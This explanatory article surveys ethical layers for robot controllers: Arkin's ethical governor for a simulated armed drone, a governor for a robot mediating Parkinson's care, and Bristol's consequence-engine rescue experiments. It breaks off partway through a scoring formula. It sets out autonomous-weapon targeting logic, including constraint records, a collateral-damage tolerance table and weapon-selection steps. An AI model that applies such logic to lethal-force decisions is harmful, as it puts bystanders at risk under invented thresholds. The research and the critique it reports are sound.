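# Ethical layers over robot controllers: how they work, and how they compare with case-based and learned machine ethics

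## What an ethical layer is and where it sits in a robot

An ethical layer is a separate program inside a robot that uses explicit ethical rules to check, rank or replace the actions proposed by the robot's ordinary software, called the robot controller. The controller works out how to do a job, such as how to reach the kitchen or which way to turn the wrist, while the ethical layer works out whether the robot should do it, given what may happen to the people nearby. The idea comes under machine ethics, which Allen, Wallach and Smit, in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), described as the attempt to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. For a long time the field produced more theory than hardware. Vanderelst and Winfield, in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017), knew of only two efforts, including their own, that had put moral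 principles into physical robots. Two years later, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues could add one more in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019).

Suppose a household robot is going to the fridge to fetch a drink when someone walks across the hall towards an open cellar hatch that they have not noticed. The robot is close enough to move into their path, and they would stop, but the detour would take it away from its errand and might bring it dangerously close to the hatch. An ordinary controller would not make the detour, because its task is to fetch the drink and its collision avoidance only keeps the robot from bumping into the person. An ethical layer is meant for cases like this. Allen and colleagues raised a very similar case when they asked whether a good multipurpose robot should rush to a stranger's aid if that delays its owner's tasks, and whether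 the owner should be able to set this behaviour.

It matters that the person does not know about the hatch. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, discuss a home robot whose owner smokes. The robot might reasonably confirm that the owner knows the risks, but it should then leave the owner alone. Likewise, if the person has just opened the hatch to go down for a bottle of wine, a robot that blocks the way is a nuisance.

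### Three levels of control, and a fourth

Robot controllers vary in design, but most fit a three-level scheme. Bremner and colleagues illustrate it with a robot fetching a beer. The top level generates a goal (retrieve the beer from the fridge), the middle level breaks the goal into tasks (move to the fridge, open the door), and the bottom level turns each task into motor actions (move forward, raise arm). The levels differ in abstraction and timescale. Users of the scheme acknowledge that it omits much about any particular robot, but it gives engineers a common place to attach a fourth layer.

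Designers choose where to attach the ethical layer. Bremner and colleagues put theirs between tasks and actions. The middle level sends it the proposed tasks, the current goal and sensor data, and the layer passes the most ethically acceptable task it has found down to the action level. In the hallway, the layer receives "move to the fridge" along with the positions of the person and the hatch. It then outputs either the same task or a different one, such as "move to a point in front of the person". They chose this position because the task level of abstraction best suited their ethical rules, so a different code of ethics might require a different position.

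Vanderelst and Winfield's layer evaluates proposals from all three levels, which it can do because it contains a model of the controller. Given a goal, the layer can work out which tasks and movements would follow and predict their consequences. It returns an evaluation of each option to the controller, which selects or inhibits options accordingly. A related experiment, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), let such a layer enforce a behaviour as well as prevent one. Checking at every level ought to catch harms that a check on tasks alone would miss, such as when an otherwise harmless task involves swinging an arm through a space where someone is standing. It also requires more predictions, and a robot has little time to make them when a person is three steps from a hatch.

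Both designs place the ethics beside the controller. *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (2023) places it on top instead. Its example, a home robot called Jeeves, has not been built. The robot's top layer holds general imperatives, such as reducing suffering, and principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The strategy, planning and cleaning layers work beneath it, so the ethics shapes plans from the start. The published description relies on the top layer to keep every behaviour in line with its values, but several layers separate those general principles from the robot's next movement. A layer that checks each task just before the robot carries it out works closer to the action.

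Vanderelst and Winfield argue for a separate ethical layer on engineering grounds. A checker that runs just before execution works as a fail-safe, and people can examine and verify it separately from the rest of the controller. They concede that the controller's existing levels could perform the same functions, and that people probably make ethical decisions with the same mental processes they use for other decisions.

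A drawback of this separation is that a layer that only judges the controller's proposals depends on the controller for its options. If the controller proposes three routes to the fridge, ranking them cannot produce a detour towards the hatch. Bremner and colleagues therefore let their layer generate its own options when all the controller's proposals turn out badly. A candidate action is any option that the layer compares, whichever part of the robot proposed it.

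### The layer as an expert system

The layer works much like an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1970s and 1980s that applies a specialist's knowledge, written as rules, to the facts of a case. An expert system has four main parts. A store of facts describes the case, such as a patient's symptoms. A rule base holds the expert's knowledge in if-then form. An inference engine finds the rules that apply to the facts and draws conclusions. An explanation facility reports which rules led to the result, so that a doctor can see why the program suggested a diagnosis.

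Each part has a counterpart in the layer that Bremner and colleagues built. The facts come from a belief base, which lists the candidate actions and whether danger is close, and from measurements that accompany each candidate, such as how near the person would get to the hazard. The rule base is a short set of ethical rules in a fixed order of priority. The inference engine is a cycle that reads in new facts, finds a rule whose condition they satisfy, and executes it, taking the first in the list if several apply. The explanation part is a log, the "ethical black box", which they modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. Suppose the person would reach the hatch if the robot continued to the fridge but not if it intercepted them, and the highest-priority rule is to choose the action that keeps people further from danger. The engine selects the interception, and an investigator can use the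 log to reconstruct why.

Robotics papers rarely call an ethical layer an "expert system". Dennis and Fisher use the term "rule-based system" and call their own proposed design an "ethical arbiter", which reasons over evidence from several specialised modules, each responsible for one concern such as safety or privacy. "Expert system" describes what the layer does rather than a tradition its builders claim, and it fits more loosely in some places than in others.

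A robot has to extract its facts from sensors and predictions, whereas a doctor can type symptoms into an expert system. Dennis and Fisher reviewed the existing ethical systems and found that the case studies either used very simple methods to extract these facts or had an outside source supply them. This is a serious gap, because even the most careful rules won't help a robot that hasn't detected the hatch.

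Robot ethics lacks the recognised specialists that medicine has, and nobody has settled which ethical rules a robot should follow, even in simple situations. Winfield and the other Bristol researchers used the Three Laws from Isaac Asimov's science fiction as a test code, without recommending them. Under these laws, a robot must keep humans from harm, obey them, and protect itself, in that order of priority.

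The comparison also fits some layers better than others. Vanderelst and Winfield distinguish their design from systems that reason with logical statements. Their design predicts outcomes and scores the desirability of each with a single number. Such a program has ethical rules, but they are implicit in a formula. Bremner and colleagues later dropped the single number because the resulting decisions were hard for people to understand and hard for verification tools to handle.

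### Two tools: BDI agents and model checking

The rule-following part of these layers is often a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. The philosopher Michael Bratman worked out these concepts, and computer scientists later based programming languages on them. Beliefs are entries in a data store that record the program's information about its surroundings, and they may be wrong. Desires are the program's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Explicit rules link the beliefs and goals to what the program does next, so people can trace a choice back to the reasons for it.

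Model checking examines such a program exhaustively, whereas ordinary testing covers only the situations that someone thought to stage. An engineer writes a specification in formal logic, for example that the layer never selects an action if another one would keep the person safer. The engineer also needs a finite model of all the ways the program could run. A tool then explores every one of them and either confirms that the specification always holds or produces a counterexample.

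Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can show that a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world. They say model checking can show at most that the robot acts for the right reasons, given its information. If the belief base wrongly lists the hatch as shut, even a fully verified layer will let the robot carry on to the fridge.

### How ethical is such a robot?

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, and Moor counts even a digital watch if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. His examples are aircraft collision warning devices and cash machines that check an account before paying out. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information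 about a variety of situations, works from general principles, and finds reasonable resolutions when those principles conflict. A full ethical agent does this too, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as adult humans do.

For robots, the important distinction is between implicit and explicit ethical agents. A robot that halts whenever someone steps in front of it is an implicit ethical agent, because its designers considered harm in advance and the robot only carries out the response they chose. With an ethical layer, the same robot compares what would happen to the person under each candidate action and applies a rule about harm to the results. Alan Winfield claimed in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015) that his group's robot was an explicit ethical agent for this reason. He also called it an "ethical zombie" because it follows hard-coded rules and could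 not justify its decisions afterwards.

That last admission exposes some disagreement about the category. Winfield treats the ability to justify a decision as a mark of full ethical agents, while Dennis and Fisher take Moor to require it of explicit ones. Moor mentions justification in connection with both and reserves only the metaphysical features for full agents. On his account, a layer that can report its reasons is a better explicit agent, but still an explicit one. His definition also requires sensitive judgement and the ability to handle a variety of situations, which a robot that can only step between a person and a hazard meets only in a limited sense.

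Explicit rules can be consequentialist, judging an action by its results, such as how close the person comes to the hatch. They can also be duty-based, or deontological, judging an action by whether it respects an obligation such as keeping a promise or not deceiving anyone, even where breaking the obligation would turn out better. Robot builders have leaned towards consequentialist rules because a simulator can estimate an action's results. Duties are harder to program in so far as they concern motives, since it is unclear what would count as a robot's motive. In practice the two kinds mix. For example, Asimov's second law reads like a duty to obey, but a robot can apply it by predicting how close each action would bring it to the place where its owner sent it.

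### Where the rules come from

Approaches also differ in where the ethics come from. This division goes back to *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005), and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) restates it for engineers. In a top-down approach, people choose a set of ethical rules, perhaps from a moral theory, and build a decision procedure around them. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns or evolves a sense of right and wrong without explicit guidance from any one theory. A hybrid, in the original sense, starts with rules or values and then modifies them. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* also uses the word for a system that combines logical rules with machine learning. This second sense describes the technique, not the origin of the ethics, so a system can be a hybrid in one sense but not the other.

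The ethical layers described so far are top-down, so the standard objection to that approach applies to them. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, points out that designers must decide beforehand which rules to include, so the robot will cope badly with situations they did not foresee. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* responds that the approach is still reasonable, even preferable, where the ethical questions have fairly uncontroversial answers. Charisi and colleagues similarly recommend logical methods for limited domains with predictable situations. Warning someone about an open hatch surely falls within such a domain. Physically blocking an adult's path is a little less clear, and a robot that roams a whole household will soon meet cases on which its owners disagree.

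Four questions help distinguish an ethical layer from its rivals. The first is where the ethical content comes from, which could be a programmer's rules, a moral theory, a stock of decided cases, or training. The second is when that content affects the robot's behaviour. A program that can only veto actions might stop the robot from pushing someone into the hatch but still let it roll past while they fall. The third is whether the robot can afterwards give the owner the actual reason it abandoned the drink. The fourth is what anyone can check before the robot enters the house. Engineers may be able to examine the rule that puts the person ahead of the errand, or they may only be able to try the robot in a hundred hallways and count how often it turns aside.

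## Stopping an action before the robot carries it out

The simplest thing an ethical layer can do is block an action. The robot controller proposes an action, the layer checks it against a list of rules, and if it breaks one, the command is not sent to the motors. A layer that mainly blocks or modifies proposals is called an ethical governor. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues credit Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with the earliest practical proposal for one. Arkin built a prototype with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan in 2009.

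Arkin's group worked with a simulated armed drone. War suited a rule-based design because the rules already existed. The laws of war apply to every mission, and commanders add rules of engagement for a particular one. The group borrowed the word "governor" from James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. The drone's governor keeps it within legal and ethical limits, which apply only to lethal force.

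### One cycle of the governor

The governor is the last component in the chain of control before the actuators. Arkin called it a "bolt on" component in an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*.

A cycle starts when the controller proposes to fire. An evidence generator receives the proposal, along with the drone's perceptions and mission data such as the boundaries of the "kill zone" where the drone may attack. The generator turns these into logical assertions, such as "the target is within the kill zone", and posts them on a blackboard, a shared memory that the rest of the governor can read. The governor recomputes this evidence for every new proposal.

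A second component then fetches the active constraints from two databases. One holds the laws of war, and the design requires two-key permission to change it. The other holds the current mission's rules of engagement. Each constraint is a small record, and the one that protects cultural property looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
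| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Bans attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The classification field lets the governor order constraints by class. The governor uses the logical form for its reasoning. The origin and descriptions are for people, so an operator who asks why the drone did not fire gets a sentence of law rather than a string of variables. "Discriminated" means that the drone has identified the target with enough certainty.

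The constraint interpreter, a logic program written in Lisp, now matches the assertions on the blackboard to the logical forms. A constraint is true when the evidence meets its conditions, so a true prohibition means that the attack would break a rule. Let F be the set of active prohibitions and O the set of active obligations. The decision rule is:

**Permit the attack only if every constraint in F is false and at least one constraint in O is true. Otherwise replace the attack with no attack.**

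In symbols, the condition is (∀c ∈ F: ¬c) ∧ (∃c ∈ O: c). The second half makes the rule stricter than a list of bans, because even if nothing forbids the attack, the drone may fire only if some rule of engagement requires it to. The algorithm runs only while the drone has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility.

If an attack passes, the system then checks proportionality by weighing the expected harm to bystanders and buildings against the importance of the target. It starts with the most effective weapon and considers the positions from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards any position that would violate a prohibition and keeps the one with the least "carnage", an estimate based on casualties and structural damage. If even attacking from that position would do too much damage, the system tries a less effective weapon.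 If no weapons remain, the attack fails the check.

The result goes to the final gate, the "lethality permitter", which either passes the attack on to the actuators or suppresses it. If it suppresses the attack, the drone resumes its mission. The governor also reports which constraint failed to the robot's planning system, so the robot or its commander can look for another course of action.

### A cemetery and a convoy

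Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for autonomous robots. They set the drone's controller to attack every enemy target it identified, so any restraint would have to come from the governor.

In the first scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside a kill zone, and the controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator posts four relevant assertions: the target is within the kill zone, the drone has discriminated it, it is a muster of soldiers, and it is close to a cultural landmark, because the research group's data counted a cemetery as one. Both conditions in the cultural-property constraint hold, so the constraint is true and F fails. The gate then suppresses the attack, and the planner receives the reason. The number of soldiers doesn't affect the result, because no obligation can override a prohibition.

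The second scenario is harder. An enemy convoy stands between a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the target itself, and the obligation to engage enemy convoys is true, so the proposal reaches the proportionality check. There the governor consults a table of how much collateral damage it will tolerate at each level of military necessity:

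| Military necessity | No damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The mission's targets have a necessity of 2. The governor rejects release positions that would damage the hospital, because the laws of war protect it outright, and positions that would damage the apartment building, because the toll would be too high. It selects a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

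So the governor combines the two kinds of ethics that the previous section distinguished. The prohibitions work like duties, and no benefit can override them. The governor counts casualties only when comparing the actions that the prohibitions allow.

The order in which the algorithm searches through weapons also matters to the people in the taxi. The drone used a 500-pound bomb. In the group's example figures, this bomb is 90% effective against a small convoy and has a non-combatant damage radius of 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile is 20% effective and has a radius of 20 feet. The published algorithm stops at the first weapon with a tolerable release position, so it never checks whether the missile would have spared the taxi. Arkin described proportionality to Weng as finding a weapon sufficient for the target that does no more damage than absolutely necessary. The algorithm's standard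 is looser, because it minimises the damage from one weapon at a time.

These numbers are all hypothetical, as the designers stated. The two scenarios show that the logic runs as intended when the inputs are right, but they don't measure how often the governor would miss an attack it should have stopped or stop one needlessly. Winfield and colleagues note that nobody tested this governor on real robots, and Arkin told Weng that his group had meant it as a proof of concept, not as a system to deploy.

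### The weak points of a veto

The check depends on accurate assertions, and the designers called accurate target identification a major assumption of their research. They proposed that the perceptual system attach a certainty to each classification, such as "combatant", and that the drone not fire if the certainty was below a threshold fixed before the mission. A high threshold prevents some wrongful attacks, but it can't catch a wrong classification that has been given high certainty. Missing information can also cause errors. If the map omits the cemetery, the cultural-property constraint evaluates to false and the interpreter permits the attack, even though it is working correctly. Some governors replace hand-set thresholds with learned estimates of risk, but these can also be wrong with high certainty.

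A second weakness, unrelated to sensors, is that a governor of Arkin's type can allow harm that the robot could have prevented. Winfield and colleagues describe a pedestrian who stops a child, absorbed in her phone, from walking into a large hole in the pavement. They consider this a moral act because it expresses care for the child's safety and well-being. Suppose the household robot has such a governor, and its controller proposes "move to the fridge". The governor passes the action because it strikes nobody, invades nobody's privacy and breaks no prohibition. The robot heads for the fridge, and the person walks into the open cellar hatch behind it.

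The set of obligations doesn't solve this problem in this design, because the interpreter checks them only after the controller has proposed an attack, and uses them as a further condition for permitting it. An obligation therefore never starts an action. The governor does have a few small positive powers. It can shift a weapon's release position, and if a target has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. It can also request a new plan, but only after refusing an old one, and the fridge errand gives it no reason to refuse. A detour would require a layer that generates its own candidate actions.

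The veto also relies on doing nothing being safe. This is usually reasonable for a drone deciding whether to fire, since it can keep flying and try again. But a care robot that freezes halfway through lifting someone out of bed is not in a safe state, so its designers would have to work out a replacement action for each stage of the lift.

### Is "governor" the right idea?

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias objects to the concept of a governor itself, calling the metaphor dangerously misleading. A steam engine's governor conflicts with nobody's interests, but the designers and operators of an armed robot have an interest in the attacks that its governor exists to prevent. Matthias argues that this conflict makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

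Some of Arkin's remarks in interviews about the project bear on Matthias's objection, though he did not answer it point by point. Paul Hyman reported in Communications of the ACM that Arkin sees military reasons for obeying the laws of war, because violations bring war-crimes charges, damage soldiers' morale and turn local populations hostile. If he is right, the operator's interests are mixed, and a governor might serve some of them.

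However, another component of Arkin's design, the responsibility advisor, lets the human operator override the governor. The operator can stop the robot from shooting, or insist on an attack that the governor has blocked. In the second case, the robot must first give the reason for the block, two people must sign off on the attack, and a message goes to military lawyers for later review. Arkin hoped this would discourage illegal attacks, and it probably would discourage some, but two determined officers could still fire, and the lawyers belong to the same military. The governor makes a forbidden attack slower, more visible and easier to trace to a person, but "impossible" seems too strong a word for what such a system can do, and "control" is too strong as well.

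In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, Matthias also argues that an ethical governor leaves out conscience and dissent, which he considers central to morality, because it assumes a correct "reference" action from which the machine must not stray. He compares it to a mechanical governor, which measures a deviation from a set value and corrects it. Arkin's governor can refuse an attack, even one the controller urgently proposes, but only on grounds that its programmers supplied, and it cannot conclude that one of those grounds is wrong.

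The ethical adaptor is the closest thing to a conscience in Arkin's wider design. If a weapon does more damage than the robot predicted, the adaptor raises a value that Arkin compares to guilt, which makes the robot less likely to release the weapon in similar circumstances. If the value rises high enough, the robot stops engaging targets altogether. This partly handles the consequences of a mistaken estimate, but it doesn't answer Matthias, because it is another feedback loop that corrects a deviation.

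He also accuses the proposal of confusing laws, the rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. The records do keep some of these apart, since every constraint has an origin field and the two databases separate permanent law from mission orders. But the interpreter then applies all the constraints in one test, and any action that passes is called "ethical". In the convoy scenario, the test can establish at most that the encoded rules allow the attack, not whether anyone should bomb a convoy beside an occupied taxi.

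This leads to perhaps his most practical worry, that experimental governors will end up regulating war ad hoc, beyond public scrutiny and democratic control. The damage table illustrates this danger. Someone has to decide that a target of necessity 2 justifies a low level of collateral damage, and in the prototype the engineers filled in the cells with invented values. A real version would put a grave political decision in twenty cells of a configuration file. However, a parliament could read and amend the table if the military were willing to publish it.

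A better table would not satisfy Matthias. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*, he said that the use of autonomous war robots could be defensible only in an alternative universe.

Arkin defends his approach mostly by limiting what he claims for it. He told Weng that nobody can at present capture all of human morality or all the laws of war, and that his group encodes only the rules relevant to a narrow task, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He would confine such robots to high-intensity war between states and keep them out of counter-insurgency. A human assigns the military necessity of each target. The robot does no learning in the field, because his group feared that it might start to generalise about whom to attack. These restrictions help with false assertions, since a narrow task contains fewer surprises, but they do not reduce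 the conflict of interest. The case of fighters gathered at a funeral, in an area with no high-priority targets, also arguably seems closer to the kind of war he would exclude.

The US Army Research Office funded the work with $300,000 over three years. Arkin told Hyman that he received little or no feedback after handing it in and did not know whether the Defense Department would ever use it.

### A governor between two people

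The governor was always intended for more than weapons. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) argue that eldercare robots, robot nannies and other service robots also need to be held to moral standards. The group's main attempt to extend the governor to such robots kept its architecture but changed what it governs.

People with Parkinson's disease often develop facial masking, a loss of control over the facial muscles that leaves their faces blank and leads caregivers to misread them. Even experienced caregivers tend to see patients with masking as more depressed and less mentally competent than patients without it, according to *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2018). *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) describes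 a robot designed to sit with the patient and caregiver during a session and step in when either one's dignity is at risk.

The drone's governor examines an action that the robot is about to take. The mediator's governor examines what the two people are doing, and the robot's own action comes out at the end. Its "prohibitions" and "obligations" apply mostly to the patient. Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with if-then rules, because the system now has to choose among several possible responses where the drone's governor only had to grant or withhold permission. Each rule has the same fields as a constraint plus one more, which triggers a set of responses. They drew the rules from clinical manuals:

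| Rule | Condition that triggers it | Example of the robot's response |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice exceeds their own average by a set margin for a set time | "Let's calm down now." |
| No foul language | The number of foul words passes a limit | As for yelling |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, beyond an "uh-huh" or "I see" | As for yelling |
| No withdrawal | The patient stays silent for longer than a set time | Asks whether the patient feels bad, or tells a joke |
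| Stay in the session | A pressure sensor finds the seat empty for longer than a set time | Asks the patient to come back |
| Safety first | The situation matches a risk in the system's records | "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." |

The time limits filter out harmless events, such as a patient shifting position and briefly taking their weight off the seat sensor. If several rules fire at once, the robot follows an expert's order of priority, with safety at the top. It speaks one line from the most urgent set of responses and may add gestures from the others if they don't require the same motors. It also keeps a short history so it can drop a response that has already failed.

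Unlike the drone's governor, the safety rule can fire without a proposed action. Winfield and colleagues describe a scenario in which an adviser asks the patient to take a medicine and the robot warns that, according to earlier records, the patient reacted badly to it. In the hallway, a rule of this kind could make the robot shout a warning while the controller was still considering only actions involving the fridge. But the designers' list of risks comes from the patient's medical history and the doctor's instructions, so it would include a drug allergy but not an open cellar hatch, unless someone had added it.

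Before building the robot, Shim and Arkin asked an occupational-therapy expert on Parkinson's disease to review the rules. The expert wanted safety to outrank everything else and the patient's history to play a larger part, and warned that the robot's lines should not blame patients. Shim and Arkin revised the system accordingly.

The warning about blame proved hard to follow. In 2017 Shim, Arkin and Pettinati put the governor on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and filmed four acted scenes showing an angry outburst, withdrawal, an attempt to leave and a safety risk. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) reports that nine elderly people watched the videos and answered open-ended questions. They considered the safety intervention appropriate and essential, but disliked the other three because the robot struck them as judgemental, commanding and critical of the patient.

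Nine people watching actors on video is thin evidence, and it shows only whether the interventions seem acceptable, not whether they improve care. Shim writes in *Intervening Ethical Governor* that the target group for the interviews was people aged 60 or older, and Arkin told Weng in February 2017 that his group had not yet run tests with Parkinson's patients. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the safety rule protects the patient from something outside the conversation, while the other rules, though meant to protect the patient's dignity, correct the patient's manners in front of the caregiver. The interviewees suggested that the robot should discreetly alert the caregiver and let that person resolve the problem.

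The system already handled subtler cases more discreetly. Shim assigns them to a separate ethical adaptor, which responds with body language alone when it detects a gap between the patient's shame and the caregiver's empathy. The governor makes the robot speak only in more extreme situations.

People might also talk less freely with a robot watching. Pettinati, Arkin and Shim (2016) interviewed 44 people about increasingly personal matters with one of three robots present: a Nao that turned its head towards each speaker, a motionless Nao or a stuffed toy robot. An experimenter controlled the attentive Nao remotely. The robot's attentiveness made no difference to how deeply people disclosed personal matters, which is mildly reassuring. However, each group had only 13 to 16 members, and the participants, whose average age was 25, were neither patients nor caregivers.

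Pettinati and Arkin's 2018 model addresses the one-sidedness of the original rules by monitoring the caregiver as well as the patient. It treats an averted gaze or a raised voice from the caregiver as a problem in the relationship. The robot then responds to the most important problem or does nothing. Pettinati and Arkin planned to test the model in two stages, first comparing its assessments of a relationship with those of human observers and then letting an autonomous robot intervene.

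## Predicting what each action would lead to

A governor would let the robot continue to the fridge, because the harm comes only later, when the person reaches the open hatch. To prevent that harm, an ethical layer has to predict what will happen to the person under each of the robot's options. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built layers that do this with a consequence engine, a simulator inside the robot that predicts the outcome of each candidate action.

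### One pass through the engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a cycle that repeats for as long as the robot is running. In the hallway, one cycle would go like this:

1. A tracking system supplies the positions and headings of the robot and the person, and the engine copies them into its simulator.
2. The engine takes the first candidate action, such as "continue to the fridge", and simulates the robot carrying it out while the person keeps walking. It repeats this for every other candidate.
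3. An evaluator gives each simulated outcome two danger scores, one for the robot and one for the person.
4. A "safety/ethical logic" compares the scores, and the engine passes the weighted actions to the controller, which selects one.

The engine runs alongside the controller's main loop, so the robot could still fetch drinks with the engine switched off.

A robot could also look up outcomes in a stored table or predict them with a trained network. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), an early version of their paper on a humanoid robot, notes that this would probably take less computing than simulation. But a simulator can give a correct prediction for a situation that nobody has stored, so engineers don't have to list every hazard in advance.

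Winfield, Blum and Liu illustrate the scoring with a robot and a person both approaching a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a probable fall.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
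| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, their rule outputs the actions that are safe for the robot. When the person's safety does depend on the action, it outputs the action or actions that leave the person least unsafe. In the table this selects "ahead right", so the robot bumps into someone on purpose, which ordinary collision avoidance would not allow. In this second case the rule ignores the robot's own score, so following it literally would mean wrecking the robot to reduce the person's danger by a single point.

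The engine also has limited time to simulate actions. Each cycle lasted half a second, and the group's simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate roughly 300 seconds of activity per cycle. The group chose to look 10 seconds ahead, which left time for about 30 candidate actions. Looking 20 seconds ahead would have cut that to 15. The simulator needed more computing power than the robot had on board, so it ran on a laptop connected by wifi.

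### What the simulator assumes about people

The 2014 engine assumed that a person would keep moving in a straight line at their current speed. This is never exactly right, but the engine starts again from measured positions every half second, so the error shrinks as the robot gets closer. The map was a more serious limitation. The group programmed the simulator's world in advance, and the robot couldn't respond to changes in it. In a house, for example, such a robot couldn't account for a cellar hatch that is a hazard only when someone leaves it open.

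The later humanoid robot also inferred where the person was going. Vanderelst and Winfield gave it two possible destinations, and it picked the one closest to the direction the person was facing. It then assumed that the person would walk straight there, and would stop if the robot came within half a metre. Every rescue depends on the person stopping. This happened in the experiments because a second robot played the person, and the researchers had programmed it to stop at that distance. A real person might step around the robot and into the hatch.

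The engine also needs an assumption about what the person knows. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) explains that his group's robots model people as unaware of the danger by default. In some experiments, the robot called out "danger!" to a second robot playing the person. If the second robot replied "ok, understood", the first changed its model of it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and did not intervene. A robot that did this would let someone who acknowledged the warning go down to the cellar for wine. But waiting for a reply takes time, and people sometimes say "OK" without listening.

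Two further experiments tested the straight-line model. In the first, a robot with an engine had to travel down a corridor past five robots that had only simple obstacle avoidance. Robohub's *simulation based internal models for safer robots* reports that prediction cut the average "danger ratio", a measure of how often the others came too close, from about 20% to zero. In the second, two robots with engines approached each other. They passed without trouble in four of five runs. In the remaining run, each predicted that the other would go straight on, and both turned into the same gap and had to shuffle about before they could pass.

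Winfield considers the straight-line model reasonable for someone staring at a phone. Distracted people are also the most likely to walk into a hatch, so the model suits the people most at risk. It is less reliable for an attentive person, who may change course on seeing the robot.

### One person in danger, then two

Winfield, Blum and Liu tested their engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. They marked out a virtual hole, 60 cm square, in an arena a little over two metres long. Robot A had the engine and received the position of the hole. Robot H, which stood in for the human, could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole.

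In the first trial, A was alone, and the direct route to its goal crossed the hole. A went around the hole every time. In the second trial, H drove straight at the hole. In every run, A left its route and came close enough to trigger H's obstacle avoidance, which turned H away from the hole. A then continued to its goal.

The third trial added a second proxy human, H2, heading for the hole from the same distance as H. Over the trial's 33 runs, A saved one of the two proxy humans 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, according to a blog post by Winfield (2014).

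The 14 failures are the most interesting result, because A clearly had time to save one robot. Winfield saw in the videos that A would start towards one robot, turn towards the other almost immediately, and lose so much time that it reached neither.

This happened because the engine kept no record of its previous choice and scored all the actions from scratch every half second. Because H and H2 were equally far from the hole, the actions for rescuing them had almost equal scores, and a small change in measured position could reverse the order. When A succeeded, it was by chance. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first, and A had already made progress with that rescue when the engine detected the second.

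Starting fresh each cycle also made the rescues with one person so reliable, because it corrected the straight-line prediction. The engine should therefore keep updating its predictions while committing to a choice. For example, it could continue with a rescue until the person is safe, the rescue becomes impossible, or another option becomes better by a clear margin. There was time to save one robot, so this would probably have turned many of the 14 failures into single rescues, though the trials did not test it. But if the margin is too large, the robot might keep heading for an adult who has already slowed down while a child runs towards the hatch.

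Winfield, Blum and Liu left out any rule for choosing between H and H2, arguing that ethicists, not engineers, should decide it. That is a good reason not to program a preference for one kind of person, but the robot could commit without such a preference by choosing at random and sticking to its choice. A commenter on Winfield's post quoted a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which robots do this. Without a rule, the robot often saved nobody, so leaving it out was not neutral.

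### A humanoid robot with fewer options

Vanderelst and Winfield then built a layer for the Nao, with a second Nao playing the human. The e-puck's engine covered a grid of about 30 points, but this layer sampled only five: two marked locations in the arena and three points along the human's predicted path. It discarded any point that the robot couldn't reach before the human did. They cite evidence that people also consider only two or three alternatives at a time.

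The layer scored safety by distance. If *d* is the predicted final distance from the danger in metres, the score is

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives 0.08 at the danger itself, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. Let *q*ₕ be the person's score and *q*ᵣ the robot's. The 2016 version combines them as follows:

- If nobody has given an order and *q*ₕ is above 0.75, the total is *q*ₕ + *q*ᵣ.
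- In all other cases, the total is *q*ₕ.

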